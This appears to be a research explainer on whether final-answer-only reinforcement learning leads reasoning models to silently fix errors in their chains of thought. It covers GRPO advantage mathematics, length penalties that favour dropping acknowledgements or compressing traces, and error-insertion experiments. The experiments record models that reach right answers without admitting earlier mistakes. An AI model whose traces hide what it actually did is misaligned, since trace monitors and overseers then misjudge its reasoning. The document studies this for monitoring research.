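# Does rewarding only the final answer produce reasoning traces with silently repaired errors?

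## What silent repair is and what outcome-only training can see

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Developers teach models to reason this way largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually depends only on the final answer, so a trace with a mistake in it can still earn full marks. One way this happens is silent repair, where the trace contains an error that would lead to a wrong answer if followed, but the answer is right and no text acknowledges the error.

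A school word problem gives an example of silent repair. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, which brings in 18 dollars. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a faulty opening for this problem, containing the sum 3 + 4 = 6, and put it at the start of the trace of an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The model continued from the error, calculating 16 − 6 = 10 eggs to sell and 10 × 2 = 20 dollars, and the trace ended there. In the answer that followed, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and got nine eggs and 18 dollars, without mentioning the earlier result of 20 dollars.

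The model could also have flagged the slip, or gone down with it. A program that compares the final number with 18 would score the three endings like this:

| Ending | What follows 3 + 4 = 6 | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent repair | The trace reaches 20 dollars; the answer uses 7 instead of 6, without comment | 18 | 1 |
| Acknowledged correction | "Wait, 3 + 4 is 7, not 6", then nine eggs | 18 | 1 |
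| Error propagation | Ten eggs, 20 dollars, and the answer repeats the 20 | 20 | 0 |

A reader of the trace can tell the top two rows apart, but the checker cannot. The difference matters to a trace monitor, a person or program that reads the trace to judge or predict what the model does. A monitor that followed Janet's trace to its end would have predicted 20 dollars. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for reading a trace this way: the answer has to depend on the trace, and the steps have to be explicit and reliable enough to lead an outsider to the same answer. A trace is load-bearing if its content determines the answer, so that changing a step changes the answer.

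### How the reward works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is training on problems whose answers a program can check. It usually relies on an outcome-only reward, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}$$

Here x is the problem, y is the final answer, and the bold 1 equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The steps of the trace, z, do not appear in the formula. This makes the reward easy to compute, since nobody has to read the steps. It also makes the reward sparse, because the single number given at the end does not indicate which step earned or lost the point.

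In each round of training, the model answers the same problem several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts differ, and the checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. In a common variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

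Suppose Janet's problem gets eight attempts: three clean solutions, one acknowledged correction, one silent repair and three error propagations. Five of the eight are right, so the average reward is 0.625. Every right attempt has an advantage of +0.375 and every wrong one −0.625. (GRPO usually rescales these numbers, which does not change their order.) The silent repair therefore gets the same advantage as a clean solution. In the basic method, the advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training on the silent repair makes the wrong sum 3 + 4 = 6 more likely. The three error propagations contain the same sum and make it less likely, so training on the whole group does not necessarily make the slip more common.

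Process supervision is the alternative. It scores or demonstrates the reasoning steps themselves. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it, the process reward for a trace of T steps is a sum of T scores:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Each score rates one step, given the problem and the trace up to that point. The scores can come from people or from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a trace. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al.), the best-known early work, released PRM800K, a dataset for supervising individual steps, and showed that such supervision can improve mathematical reasoning. A competent step scorer would mark down 3 + 4 = 6 regardless of the final answer. But step scores cost more to collect than final-answer scores, and a badly specified step score is easier for the model being trained to exploit.

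### Restoration errors

The idea behind silent repair goes back to *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on long multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. They turned each worked solution into a graph where every intermediate value is a node, with arrows running into it from the values the model used to compute it. For each node, they checked whether the value is right and whether it follows from the values that feed into it.

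Janet's eggs make a small graph of this kind. If the trace has 3 + 4 = 6, the 6 is a local error, because the inputs are right but the computation is wrong. If it continues with 16 − 6 = 10, the 10 is a propagation error, a correct computation on a wrong input. If it instead continues with 16 − 6 = 9, the 9 is the right number of eggs but does not follow from 16 and 6. Dziri and colleagues call this a restoration error.

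Dziri and colleagues found many restoration errors in the puzzles and the dynamic programming task, and took them as a sign of memorisation. In multiplication, restoration errors were close to zero, yet 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems had at least one error in the graph. This percentage is a trace error rate, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. They suspected that the models had seen many multiplication problems with their results in training, but far fewer of the intermediate steps.

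Their theory treats recovery as luck. Let ε be the chance of a new error at each step, and c the highest chance that a wrong value turns back into the right one. The probability s of having the right value after n steps then obeys

$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

and in a long chain it falls towards a ceiling of c/(c + ε). With a 5% error rate and a 1% recovery rate, the ceiling is about 17%. Raise the recovery rate to 20% and it becomes 80%. Dziri and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that c is far smaller than ε, because a wrong input should give the right output only by accident. For a model that repairs its errors systematically, that assumption fails, and a good part of its accuracy on long problems may come from repair. Whether the model announces the repair makes no difference to the arithmetic.

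The 2023 definition doesn't depend on whether the model acknowledges its error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) added this condition, defining a restoration error as a mistake that the model silently corrects in a later step or in the final answer. In its example, which involves no tampering, GPT-4o was working on a problem about bananas in a basket and wrote y = 2 × y, which holds only if y is zero. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140 and reached the right answer without mentioning the earlier equation. The change of definition matters for the DeepSeek answer about Janet's eggs, which is plainly a case of silent repair. Every line after the end of the trace is a correct computation on correct inputs, so on a strict reading of the 2023 definition the answer contains no restoration error.

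Researchers also disagree about what counts as silent. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, describe a recovery as faithful when the model explicitly identifies its error and unfaithful when no text identifies it. But their annotation rules also count a recovery as faithful if the model only redoes the calculation or states the correct value straight after the error. The DeepSeek answer might well pass as faithful under those rules, since it redoes the whole sum. In another borderline case, from *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash changed course after an inserted arithmetic error and reached the right answer without naming the error. From here on, a correction counts as acknowledged only if the text marks the earlier step as wrong, so a recalculation alone counts as silent. Because definitions differ, rates from different papers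 can't be compared without checking how each paper defines a silent correction.

### Cases that look like silent repair

A flawed-but-correct trace has a right answer and at least one wrong or unjustified step. Silently repaired traces are one kind, so a count of flawed-but-correct traces gives only an upper bound on how many were silently repaired.

Some errors do not affect the answer. In a problem about a dragon whose flames reach 1,000 feet, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the attacker had to stand at least one foot beyond that range, but it never used the extra foot, so there was nothing to repair. Arcuschin and colleagues print this case among their examples of restoration errors, even though their automatic grader wrote that the later steps ignore the remark. This shows how easily a harmless error can be mistaken for a repaired one. Yee and colleagues used the right test, though it is slow.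 They checked by hand and kept an inserted error only if carrying it through would change the final answer.

Errors can also cancel by coincidence. In another example from Arcuschin and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 set up a price difference the wrong way round and got minus 60 dollars for a banana. Its trace attributed the negative price to a mistake in the problem statement, then dropped the minus sign and reached the correct total. It can be impossible to tell from a single trace whether an error was repaired or cancelled by luck. In 16 − 6 = 9, the 9 might be a second error that happened to cancel the first, or the model might have computed 7 internally and written 6. Repeated samples help because luck should not keep producing the same correction.

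An unjustified jump to the right answer may contain no wrong value to fix, only a missing argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked for which exponents n a certain equation has solutions in positive integers, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, saw it fail, wrote that it had examined the constraints carefully, and concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer is correct, but the trace doesn't prove it. The obvious possible explanation for such jumps is that the model remembered the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues showed that some models could recall details of old problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and they attributed the restoration errors they found to likely contamination, meaning that the test problems had been in the training data. But memory does not explain every jump. Their pipeline flagged 17 cases on the 2024 Putnam exam, which postdates the models' training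 data, and manual review confirmed 14 of them.

Finally, the model may ignore its trace. Yu and colleagues test for this by cutting the trace off at successive points, forcing an immediate answer each time, and measuring how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. After RLVR on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the average change was close to zero on 18 of 40 puzzle tasks, so the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any steps. An error in such a trace is harmless because the answer doesn't depend on it. This may also be true of the Janet's eggs example, since the DeepSeek answer starts again from 16 eggs and never uses the 20 dollars, just as it would if the model had ignored the trace and solved the problem afresh. To check for this, Phan and colleagues, who measured silent repair across several models, ran a version with the question hidden, so that the model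 had only the corrupted trace to work from, and found the same pattern.

### Tolerates, selects for, creates

"Outcome rewards encourage silent repair" can mean several things, and they do not stand or fall together.

The most modest reading is that outcome-only training doesn't penalize silent repair in attempts that reach the right answer. This follows from the formula for a pure outcome-only reward. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly argue that current RLVR gives models no incentive to get intermediate steps right or to put their reasoning into words. They expect illogical shortcuts to keep appearing unless training methods change.

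A stronger claim is that outcome-only training selects for silent repair, so that the reward makes it more common. Once a trace contains a serious error, silent repair earns more reward than letting the error propagate, but an acknowledged correction earns just as much. For training to favour silent repair over acknowledged correction, there must be another factor, such as a length limit that discourages writing "wait, that was wrong", or a tendency for silent repairs to reach the right answer more often than acknowledged ones. Evidence for this claim would be a shift from acknowledged correction to silent repair. A rise in overall recovery would not be enough, since it might consist entirely of acknowledged corrections.

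Earlier findings cast doubt on the strongest claim, that outcome-only training creates silent repair in models that did not have it before. Dziri and colleagues found restoration errors in 2023, before reasoning models trained with RLVR were common, and one of the models they tested was a GPT-3 they had fine-tuned on worked solutions, with no reward for answers. In 2024, Yee and colleagues saw GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 recover from inserted errors without comment. The developers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 disclosed little about their training, so these two models are weaker evidence than the GPT-3 case, but that case concerns restoration errors, not silent repair in the strict sense. It could still be true that a particular model begins to repair silently only after RLVR. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after training. Phan and colleagues studied only finished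 models, so they leave open whether the behaviour they found comes from pre-training or from what developers did later.

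## The formal argument: what the reward does to a flawed trace that ends in the right answer

An outcome-only reward does not score the steps of a trace, but it may still favour good steps indirectly, because good steps tend to lead to right answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea as a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The theorem follows from its assumptions, but the effect it describes weakens as a model gets better at reaching right answers from flawed traces, for example by silently repairing errors.

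### Sound traces come out ahead on average

The full GRPO formula also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of attempts and r is the reward for each. Five of the eight attempts at Janet's problem are right, so the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.48. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of about +0.77, and each wrong one about −1.29.

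Wen and colleagues call a trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete. I call such a trace "sound" to avoid confusion with a correct answer. Let p be the chance that the model writes a sound trace for a given problem, α the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. The theorem assumes that α is larger than β, and that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

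The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Putting these into the formula gives the expected advantage of each kind of trace:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

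Since α is larger than β, the expected advantage is positive for sound traces and negative for unsound ones, so on average training makes sound traces more likely.

Suppose two models each produce sound traces 30% of the time, and those traces reach the right answer 90% of the time. The table compares a model whose unsound traces reach the right answer 40% of the time with one that repairs its errors well enough for its unsound traces to do so 85% of the time.

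| | β = 0.40 | β = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.55 | 0.865 |
| Expected advantage of a sound trace | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| Expected advantage of an unsound trace | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| Advantage of any right answer | +0.90 | +0.40 |
| Advantage of any wrong answer | −1.11 | −2.53 |

In the left column, unsound traces average −0.30 only because most of them end in a wrong answer. A silently repaired trace gets +0.90, the same as a flawless one. The theorem is about averages over a class of traces, so it doesn't imply that training penalises any particular silent repair.

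In the right column, the gap between sound and unsound traces has shrunk from about 1.0 to 0.15. If β equaled α, the gap would disappear. So the pressure for soundness weakens as silent repair improves.

Research on faulty answer checkers leads to the same quantity. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. On that view β is the checker's false-positive rate, α is its true-positive rate, and α − β is a standard measure of a test's quality called Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast GRPO changes the share of bad attempts. With u for the share of unsound traces and η for the learning rate, their equation is

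$$\dot{u} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

In the example, J/σ drops from about 1.01 to 0.15, so unsound traces disappear about a seventh as fast from the same starting share. Rad and colleagues checked the sign of the effect by training a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Their slogan is "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J stays above zero, the bad share eventually goes to zero, only more slowly. This doesn't directly show that silent repair only delays the disappearance of unsound traces, because their noise was random and the model couldn't get better at producing it, whereas a model can get better at repairing its errors.

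### Every token gets the same advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), which introduced GRPO, assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) in a response when the reward depends only on the outcome. In the silently repaired solution to Janet's problem, the 6 in 3 + 4 = 6 therefore gets the same advantage, +0.77, as the 7 that later replaces it.

Tokens with the same advantage can change in probability by different amounts. A token the model was already almost certain to write can't become much more likely. The GRPO objective also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and penalises drift from a reference model.

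The original objective divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token has a weight of 1/100 in a right answer of 100 tokens and 1/120 in one of 120 tokens. Shorter right answers thus get a slightly stronger push per token, even without an added length penalty. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that averages over all tokens in the group, which removes this difference.

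Whether training makes the slip more or less likely depends on how often the model repairs it. If a share s of the attempts containing the slip end in the right answer, their average advantage is (s − μ)/σ. Training therefore discourages the slip when s is below μ, the group's average accuracy, and encourages it when s is above μ. With an average accuracy of 55%, a slip that the model repairs 95% of the time would become more likely.

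### How well the assumptions hold

Sorting traces into only two kinds, sound and unsound, hides differences among the unsound ones. In the example with β = 0.40, suppose that in 20% of all attempts the model makes a slip that it almost always repairs, so that 95% of these attempts reach the right answer. In another 50% it makes worse errors, and only 18% of those attempts reach the right answer. Together the unsound traces still reach the right answer 40% of the time, so the theorem holds with the same numbers as before. But the attempts with the repairable slip have an expected advantage of +0.80, compared with +0.70 for the sound ones. Outcome-only training can therefore encourage errors that the model reliably repairs, even while it discourages unsound reasoning overall.

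The assumption that α exceeds β can also be false. Wen and colleagues concede that biases from pre-training might lead a model to right answers by coincidence, and that training could then reinforce incorrect traces. This would happen if the model attached remembered answers to bad derivations, and those answers were right more often than the ones it actually derived.

In a group of any size, right answers never have a negative advantage, wrong answers never have a positive one, and the advantages add up to zero. If the attempts are independent, the kind of trace that ends in the right answer more often still has a higher advantage on average. But small groups more often provide no signal, because every advantage is zero when the attempts are all right or all wrong. With an average accuracy of 86.5%, all the attempts in a group of eight are right about 31% of the time. At 55% accuracy, only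 about 1% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong. DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts per question, which makes such groups much rarer. However, attempts may not be fully independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites evidence that groups with no signal occur more often than independence predicts.

The most doubtful assumption is that α and β stay fixed, or at least far apart. Accuracy is pα + (1 − p)β, so a model can raise it by writing more sound traces or by recovering from more of its unsound ones. In the example with β = 0.40, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.5 points of accuracy, and raising β by one point adds 0.7. Once β has reached 0.85, raising p by a point adds only 0.05, while raising β by a point still adds 0.7. Outcome-only training therefore rewards better recovery, which weakens the incentive for soundness. The formula doesn't show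 which of the two is easier for a model to learn. Wen and colleagues expected β to fall during training, as the model loses spurious ways of reaching right answers.

Ding and colleagues' results fit a rising β better. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome-only reward and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to check the right answers for flawed reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of the right answers stayed at about 30%, so flawed right answers became more frequent. Their frequency is (1 − p)β, so either β rose or sound traces became rarer.

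This isn't a measurement of silent repair, because the judge also flagged guesses and logical jumps, and it makes mistakes. Wen and colleagues used a different judge and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose during their training run. Ding and colleagues describe flawed traces as stepping stones that let a model reach right answers on problems it can't yet solve properly, but hinder it once it can. As evidence, they found that flawed traces were most common on problems the model rarely got right. If this account is correct, flawed traces might persist partly because the model begins to reach right answers on new problems through flawed reasoning as it learns to solve earlier ones properly.

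Two other results give reason to doubt that unsound traces will die out during training. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), GRPO with a reward for the answer and the output format raised accuracy on hard logic problems from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the soundness of the reasoning was low. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tasks where weak tests accept some wrong programs. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, such programs should gradually disappear. Their share shrank in only one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two, even in a run twice as long. Wrong programs that pass a test are only an analogy for flawed traces, and a longer run might still show a decline.

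### When the reward favours saying so

So far the argument covers recovery in general. To separate silent repair from acknowledged correction, one needs three classes: clean traces, traces that mark an error as wrong, and traces that leave an error unmarked. An unmarked error ends in silent repair if the model recovers and in error propagation if it doesn't. Each class has an expected advantage of (a − μ)/σ, where a is its chance of reaching the right answer. The difference between marking an error and leaving it unmarked is therefore

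$$\frac{a_{\text{marked}} - a_{\text{unmarked}}}{\sigma}$$

The next table assumes that 30% of traces are clean, 20% mark an error and 50% leave one unmarked. Each cell gives the chance of a right answer and the expected advantage.

| Case | Clean | Error marked | Error unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the error helps | 90%, +0.38 | 80%, +0.16 | 60%, −0.29 |
| Marking makes no difference | 90%, +0.19 | 80%, −0.08 | 80%, −0.08 |
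| No difference, but the remark costs 0.05 in reward | 90%, +0.21 | 80%, −0.19 | 80%, −0.05 |

Marking an error could help because a model chooses each token based on the text so far. "3 + 4 is 7, not 6" puts the right number where later steps can use it, whereas later steps may copy an unmarked 6. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) provides some evidence that training responds to whether such corrections help. In its experiments, reinforcement learning barely changed the total amount of backtracking but shifted it towards problems that the model could solve, and reduced futile loops of self-correction. Backtracking includes changes of plan as well as corrected errors, so this evidence matches the top row only loosely.

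The middle row may be common too. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), written reflection mostly confirms the answer the model already has and rarely changes it. A remark that doesn't change the answer doesn't increase an outcome-only reward.

But equal rewards don't guarantee that the mixture stays the same. Rad and colleagues modelled each way of solving a problem as always right or always wrong, and found that GRPO concentrates on whichever right approach was most common at the start. If the right answers start as 50% silent repairs, 30% clean solutions and 20% acknowledged corrections, silent repair displaces the other two. The model treats these approaches as separate, but a real network shares parameters among them, so the result shouldn't be taken as a forecast. In small groups, chance also shifts the mixture. The same model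 implies that training can't produce an approach that starts with zero probability, which counts against the claim that outcome-only training invents silent repair from nothing.

### Length penalties

Developers often train models to produce shorter traces to save computing costs, and this can produce the bottom row of the table. If a remark marking the error adds d tokens and each token lowers the reward by c, the remark increases the expected reward only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than c × d. At 0.001 per token, a 20-token remark has to raise that chance by more than two percentage points.

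Not every kind of length pressure favours silence. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three methods. ThinkPrune cuts responses off at a fixed limit, so a remark costs nothing unless it pushes the answer past that limit. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises deviations in both directions, which means that an extra sentence can even help if the trace is too short. The group length penalty is harsher on remarks, because it compares each response with the others on the same problem. A right answer of n tokens gets the reward

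$$1 + w\left(0.5 - \frac{n-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}\right)$$

where w is the weight of the penalty and the other two lengths are the shortest and longest in the group.

In a group of eight right answers to one problem, four might be silent repairs of 100 tokens and four acknowledged corrections of 120. An outcome-only reward gives all eight an advantage of zero. With the length term, the silent repairs get a reward of 1 + 0.5w and the acknowledged corrections 1 − 0.5w. GRPO subtracts the mean, 1, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.5w, so for any positive weight w the silent repairs have an advantage of +1 and the acknowledged corrections −1. *SmartThinker* (2026) warns more generally that a fixed length reward under GRPO can give right but longer traces a negative advantage. This is most likely on problems the model nearly always gets right, which are common for a model that repairs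 its errors well.

Length penalties reduce the kind of text in which corrections appear. In *Leash* (2025), expressions such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" fell by about 60% during training with an adaptive length penalty. In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), penalising both length and reflection made a 7-billion-parameter model's responses 40% shorter and slightly more accurate, so much of the omitted text evidently wasn't needed for the answer. But a model may write "recheck" less often because it makes fewer errors or drops pointless checks, so these figures don't show a move towards silent repair.

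Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that after length training, their models still acknowledged the influence of a user's opinion or a misleading hint about as often as before, except under very heavy compression. The traces did become less useful for predicting the model's answers to related questions in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the answers became less consistent. The first result is some evidence that length training might leave admissions of arithmetic slips in place too. Admitting a slip is different from admitting that a hint mattered, but both can take a single sentence.

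### Vestigial reasoning

Without a length penalty, text that contributes nothing can survive training indefinitely. An online essay, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanied a high reward, whether or not it caused the reward. Early in training, a model may need to write a step down to get the answer, but later it may learn to do the same work internally. The written step then no longer affects the reward, so nothing pushes the model to keep it accurate or to delete it.

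The essay's main evidence is a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model learned the rule, but its traces discussed irrelevant details. At the essay author's request, Arditi then forced the trained model to answer without writing a trace. Its agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% with a prompt that no longer asked for reasoning. The author attributed the drop to the unfamiliar format and concluded that the trace was mostly vestigial. That may be right, but a drop of 18 to 26 points is large for a choice between two options, and the trace may have helped the model decide. The rule was also simple enough to apply in one step, unlike a long calculation.

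If the account is right, a wrong sum can stay in a trace because the model no longer relies on it, and a habitual "wait, let me check" can stay for the same reason. Whether text stays depends on whether it accompanied right answers during training. Arditi and colleagues saw this when they varied the hidden rule. The model came to mention the relevant attribute more often if using it had gone with right answers before training, and less often if using it had gone with wrong ones. Training could therefore favour acknowledged corrections even if writing them down never helped, as long as attempts that contain them end right more often than attempts that leave errors unmarked.

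A reader of the essay replied that vestigial text would mostly disappear if developers trained purely on outcomes, penalised length aggressively and tested the model on familiar inputs. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but noted that this would technically be a form of process supervision, since it scores the trace. It would also give the model a reason to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a milder version of this, in which a length penalty on a task that involved tracking coin flips led a model to use abbreviations that outsiders could no longer interpret with certainty. In the loan task, the author expected a length penalty to remove the trace entirely. On Janet's problem, it could remove the stray 3 + 4 = 6, the remark that corrects it, or both, since the reward gives the model no reason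 to keep the remark.

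## What happens when an error is inserted into a trace

How strongly outcome-only training favours sound reasoning depends on how often a model recovers from its errors. That rate is hard to measure in ordinary traces because someone has to find the errors first. Researchers can avoid this search by inserting a known error into a correct trace, then checking whether the model mentions the error when it recovers.

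### The method

The procedure has five steps, illustrated here with an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026):

1. The model solves a problem, and the researchers keep the trace only if the answer is right.
2. They change one step. Where the trace added 3 apples to 5 and got 8, it now adds 7 and gets 12.
3. They delete everything after the changed step, because the later steps contain the right values and the model could copy them.
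4. The model continues from the wrong step as if it had written that step itself.
5. The researchers compare the new answer with the old one and read the new text. "So she has 8 apples total" is a silent recovery, "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7" is an acknowledged correction, and "She now has 12 apples" is error propagation.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this experiment, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. A second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, the first model continued from there, and a separate prompt then asked for the answer. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the first model calculated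 6% and then picked 4.67% from the list of options.

Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes at different positions in the trace. On average, a mistake changed the answer about half the time on algebra problems, but only about 7% of the time on easy science questions, which the model answered just as well without a trace. The researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, so an unchanged answer could mean a silent repair, an acknowledged correction or a mistake that made no difference.

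Jia and Mu object to asking for the answer in a separate turn because that encourages the model to solve the problem again from the question. In their version, the model keeps writing in the same turn. But it can still see the question, as the remark about what "the problem says" shows, so their design makes solving it again less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Error size, noise and position

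In 2024, Yee and colleagues made the distinction that Lanham's measure did not. They took 300 correct solutions per model from each of four sets of school word problems (MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K) and changed a number in each solution. Three student annotators then sorted the recoveries by hand.

Their "faithful" category also includes recoveries that only redo the calculation or restate the right value, so their "unfaithful" rates are minimum estimates of silent recovery.

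The first experiment compared errors of +1 with errors of +101. On GSM8K, the hardest of the four sets for Llama 3, the shares of all responses were:

| Model | +1, faithful | +1, unfaithful | +101, faithful | +101, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 28% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 65% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3% | 29% | 7% | 72% |

The remaining responses gave a wrong answer. All three models recovered from large errors more often than from small ones. GPT-4's extra recoveries were faithful, while those of the other two models were mostly or entirely unfaithful. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus recovered from small errors at fairly similar rates overall, but GPT-4's traces showed signs of the recovery far more often.

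In the second experiment, Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters of the text before the error with random ones, leaving the numbers unchanged. They expected the noise to make the model more likely to detect mistakes. Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate rose from between 62% and 70%, depending on the problem set, to at least 98%. Almost all of these recoveries were unfaithful, and the number of faithful ones fell from 30 in 975 responses to 7 in 974. The same noise increased GPT-4's faithful recoveries on all four sets.

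Asking Claude to notice and fix any mistakes raised its overall recovery rate by only 3 to 13 percentage points, but it raised faithful recoveries from about 3% of responses to between 12% and 17%.

The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied where the error occurred. GPT-4 recovered from at least 95% of errors in copying a number from earlier in the text, and from 74% to 79% of errors in a new calculation. When the wrong result appeared twice, the recovery rate fell to 26% to 54%. This pattern makes sense because the correct value of a miscopied number is available earlier in the text, whereas a repeated wrong value looks like confirmation.

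In one trace with a repeated error, GPT-4 repaired only part of the error. Samantha has 125 dollars and Daisy has 50 dollars more than her, but the altered text gave Samantha 123 and Daisy 173. When GPT-4 added up the total, it silently changed Samantha's amount back to 125 but left Daisy's at 173, so its answer was 2 dollars too low.

Faithful recoveries were most common after copying errors, less common after errors in new calculations, and rarest after repeated errors. Unfaithful recoveries did not follow this order. When the wrong result appeared twice, they rose from 21% to 41% on SVAMP but fell from 27% to 14% on GSM8K.

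### One mechanism or two

Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. They use dissociation, a method from neuropsychology. If a single process produced all recoveries, and the model's choice of words were incidental, anything that made recovery more likely should make both kinds more common. A change that raises one and lowers the other therefore suggests two processes.

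However, a single process could also produce opposite effects. Suppose the model has one internal signal that something is wrong. A weak signal might be enough for the model to use the right number, and a strong one might also lead it to mention the error. A larger error would then strengthen the signal and turn some silent recoveries into acknowledged ones, which is the pattern in GPT-4. Also, GPT-4 recovered from every large error on MultiArith, so a rise in one kind of recovery there had to come partly from a fall in the other.

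Claude's reaction to noise is harder to explain with one signal. If noise strengthened that signal enough to raise recovery by about 30 points, it should not have made comments on the error rarer. This is the better evidence for two mechanisms, though it rests on a few dozen faithful recoveries. Faithful and unfaithful recoveries don't always move in opposite directions, since larger errors made both more common in Llama 3.

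The mechanism is unsettled, but the experiments show that recovery from an inserted error and acknowledgement of it can change separately. Training that rewards recovery could therefore leave acknowledgement unchanged, or even reduce it.

### Harder problems, more propagation

Jia and Mu ran the experiment on a larger scale and a wider range of tasks. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from Google. They used GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They changed a number or swapped an operator in the GSM8K traces, and inserted sentences in the others, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is right. They put the errors a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the trace, which gave 21,238 labelled continuations for Gemma. They repeated the experiment on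 two other open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy before insertion | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
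| Llama | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek distill | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek distill | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek distill | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

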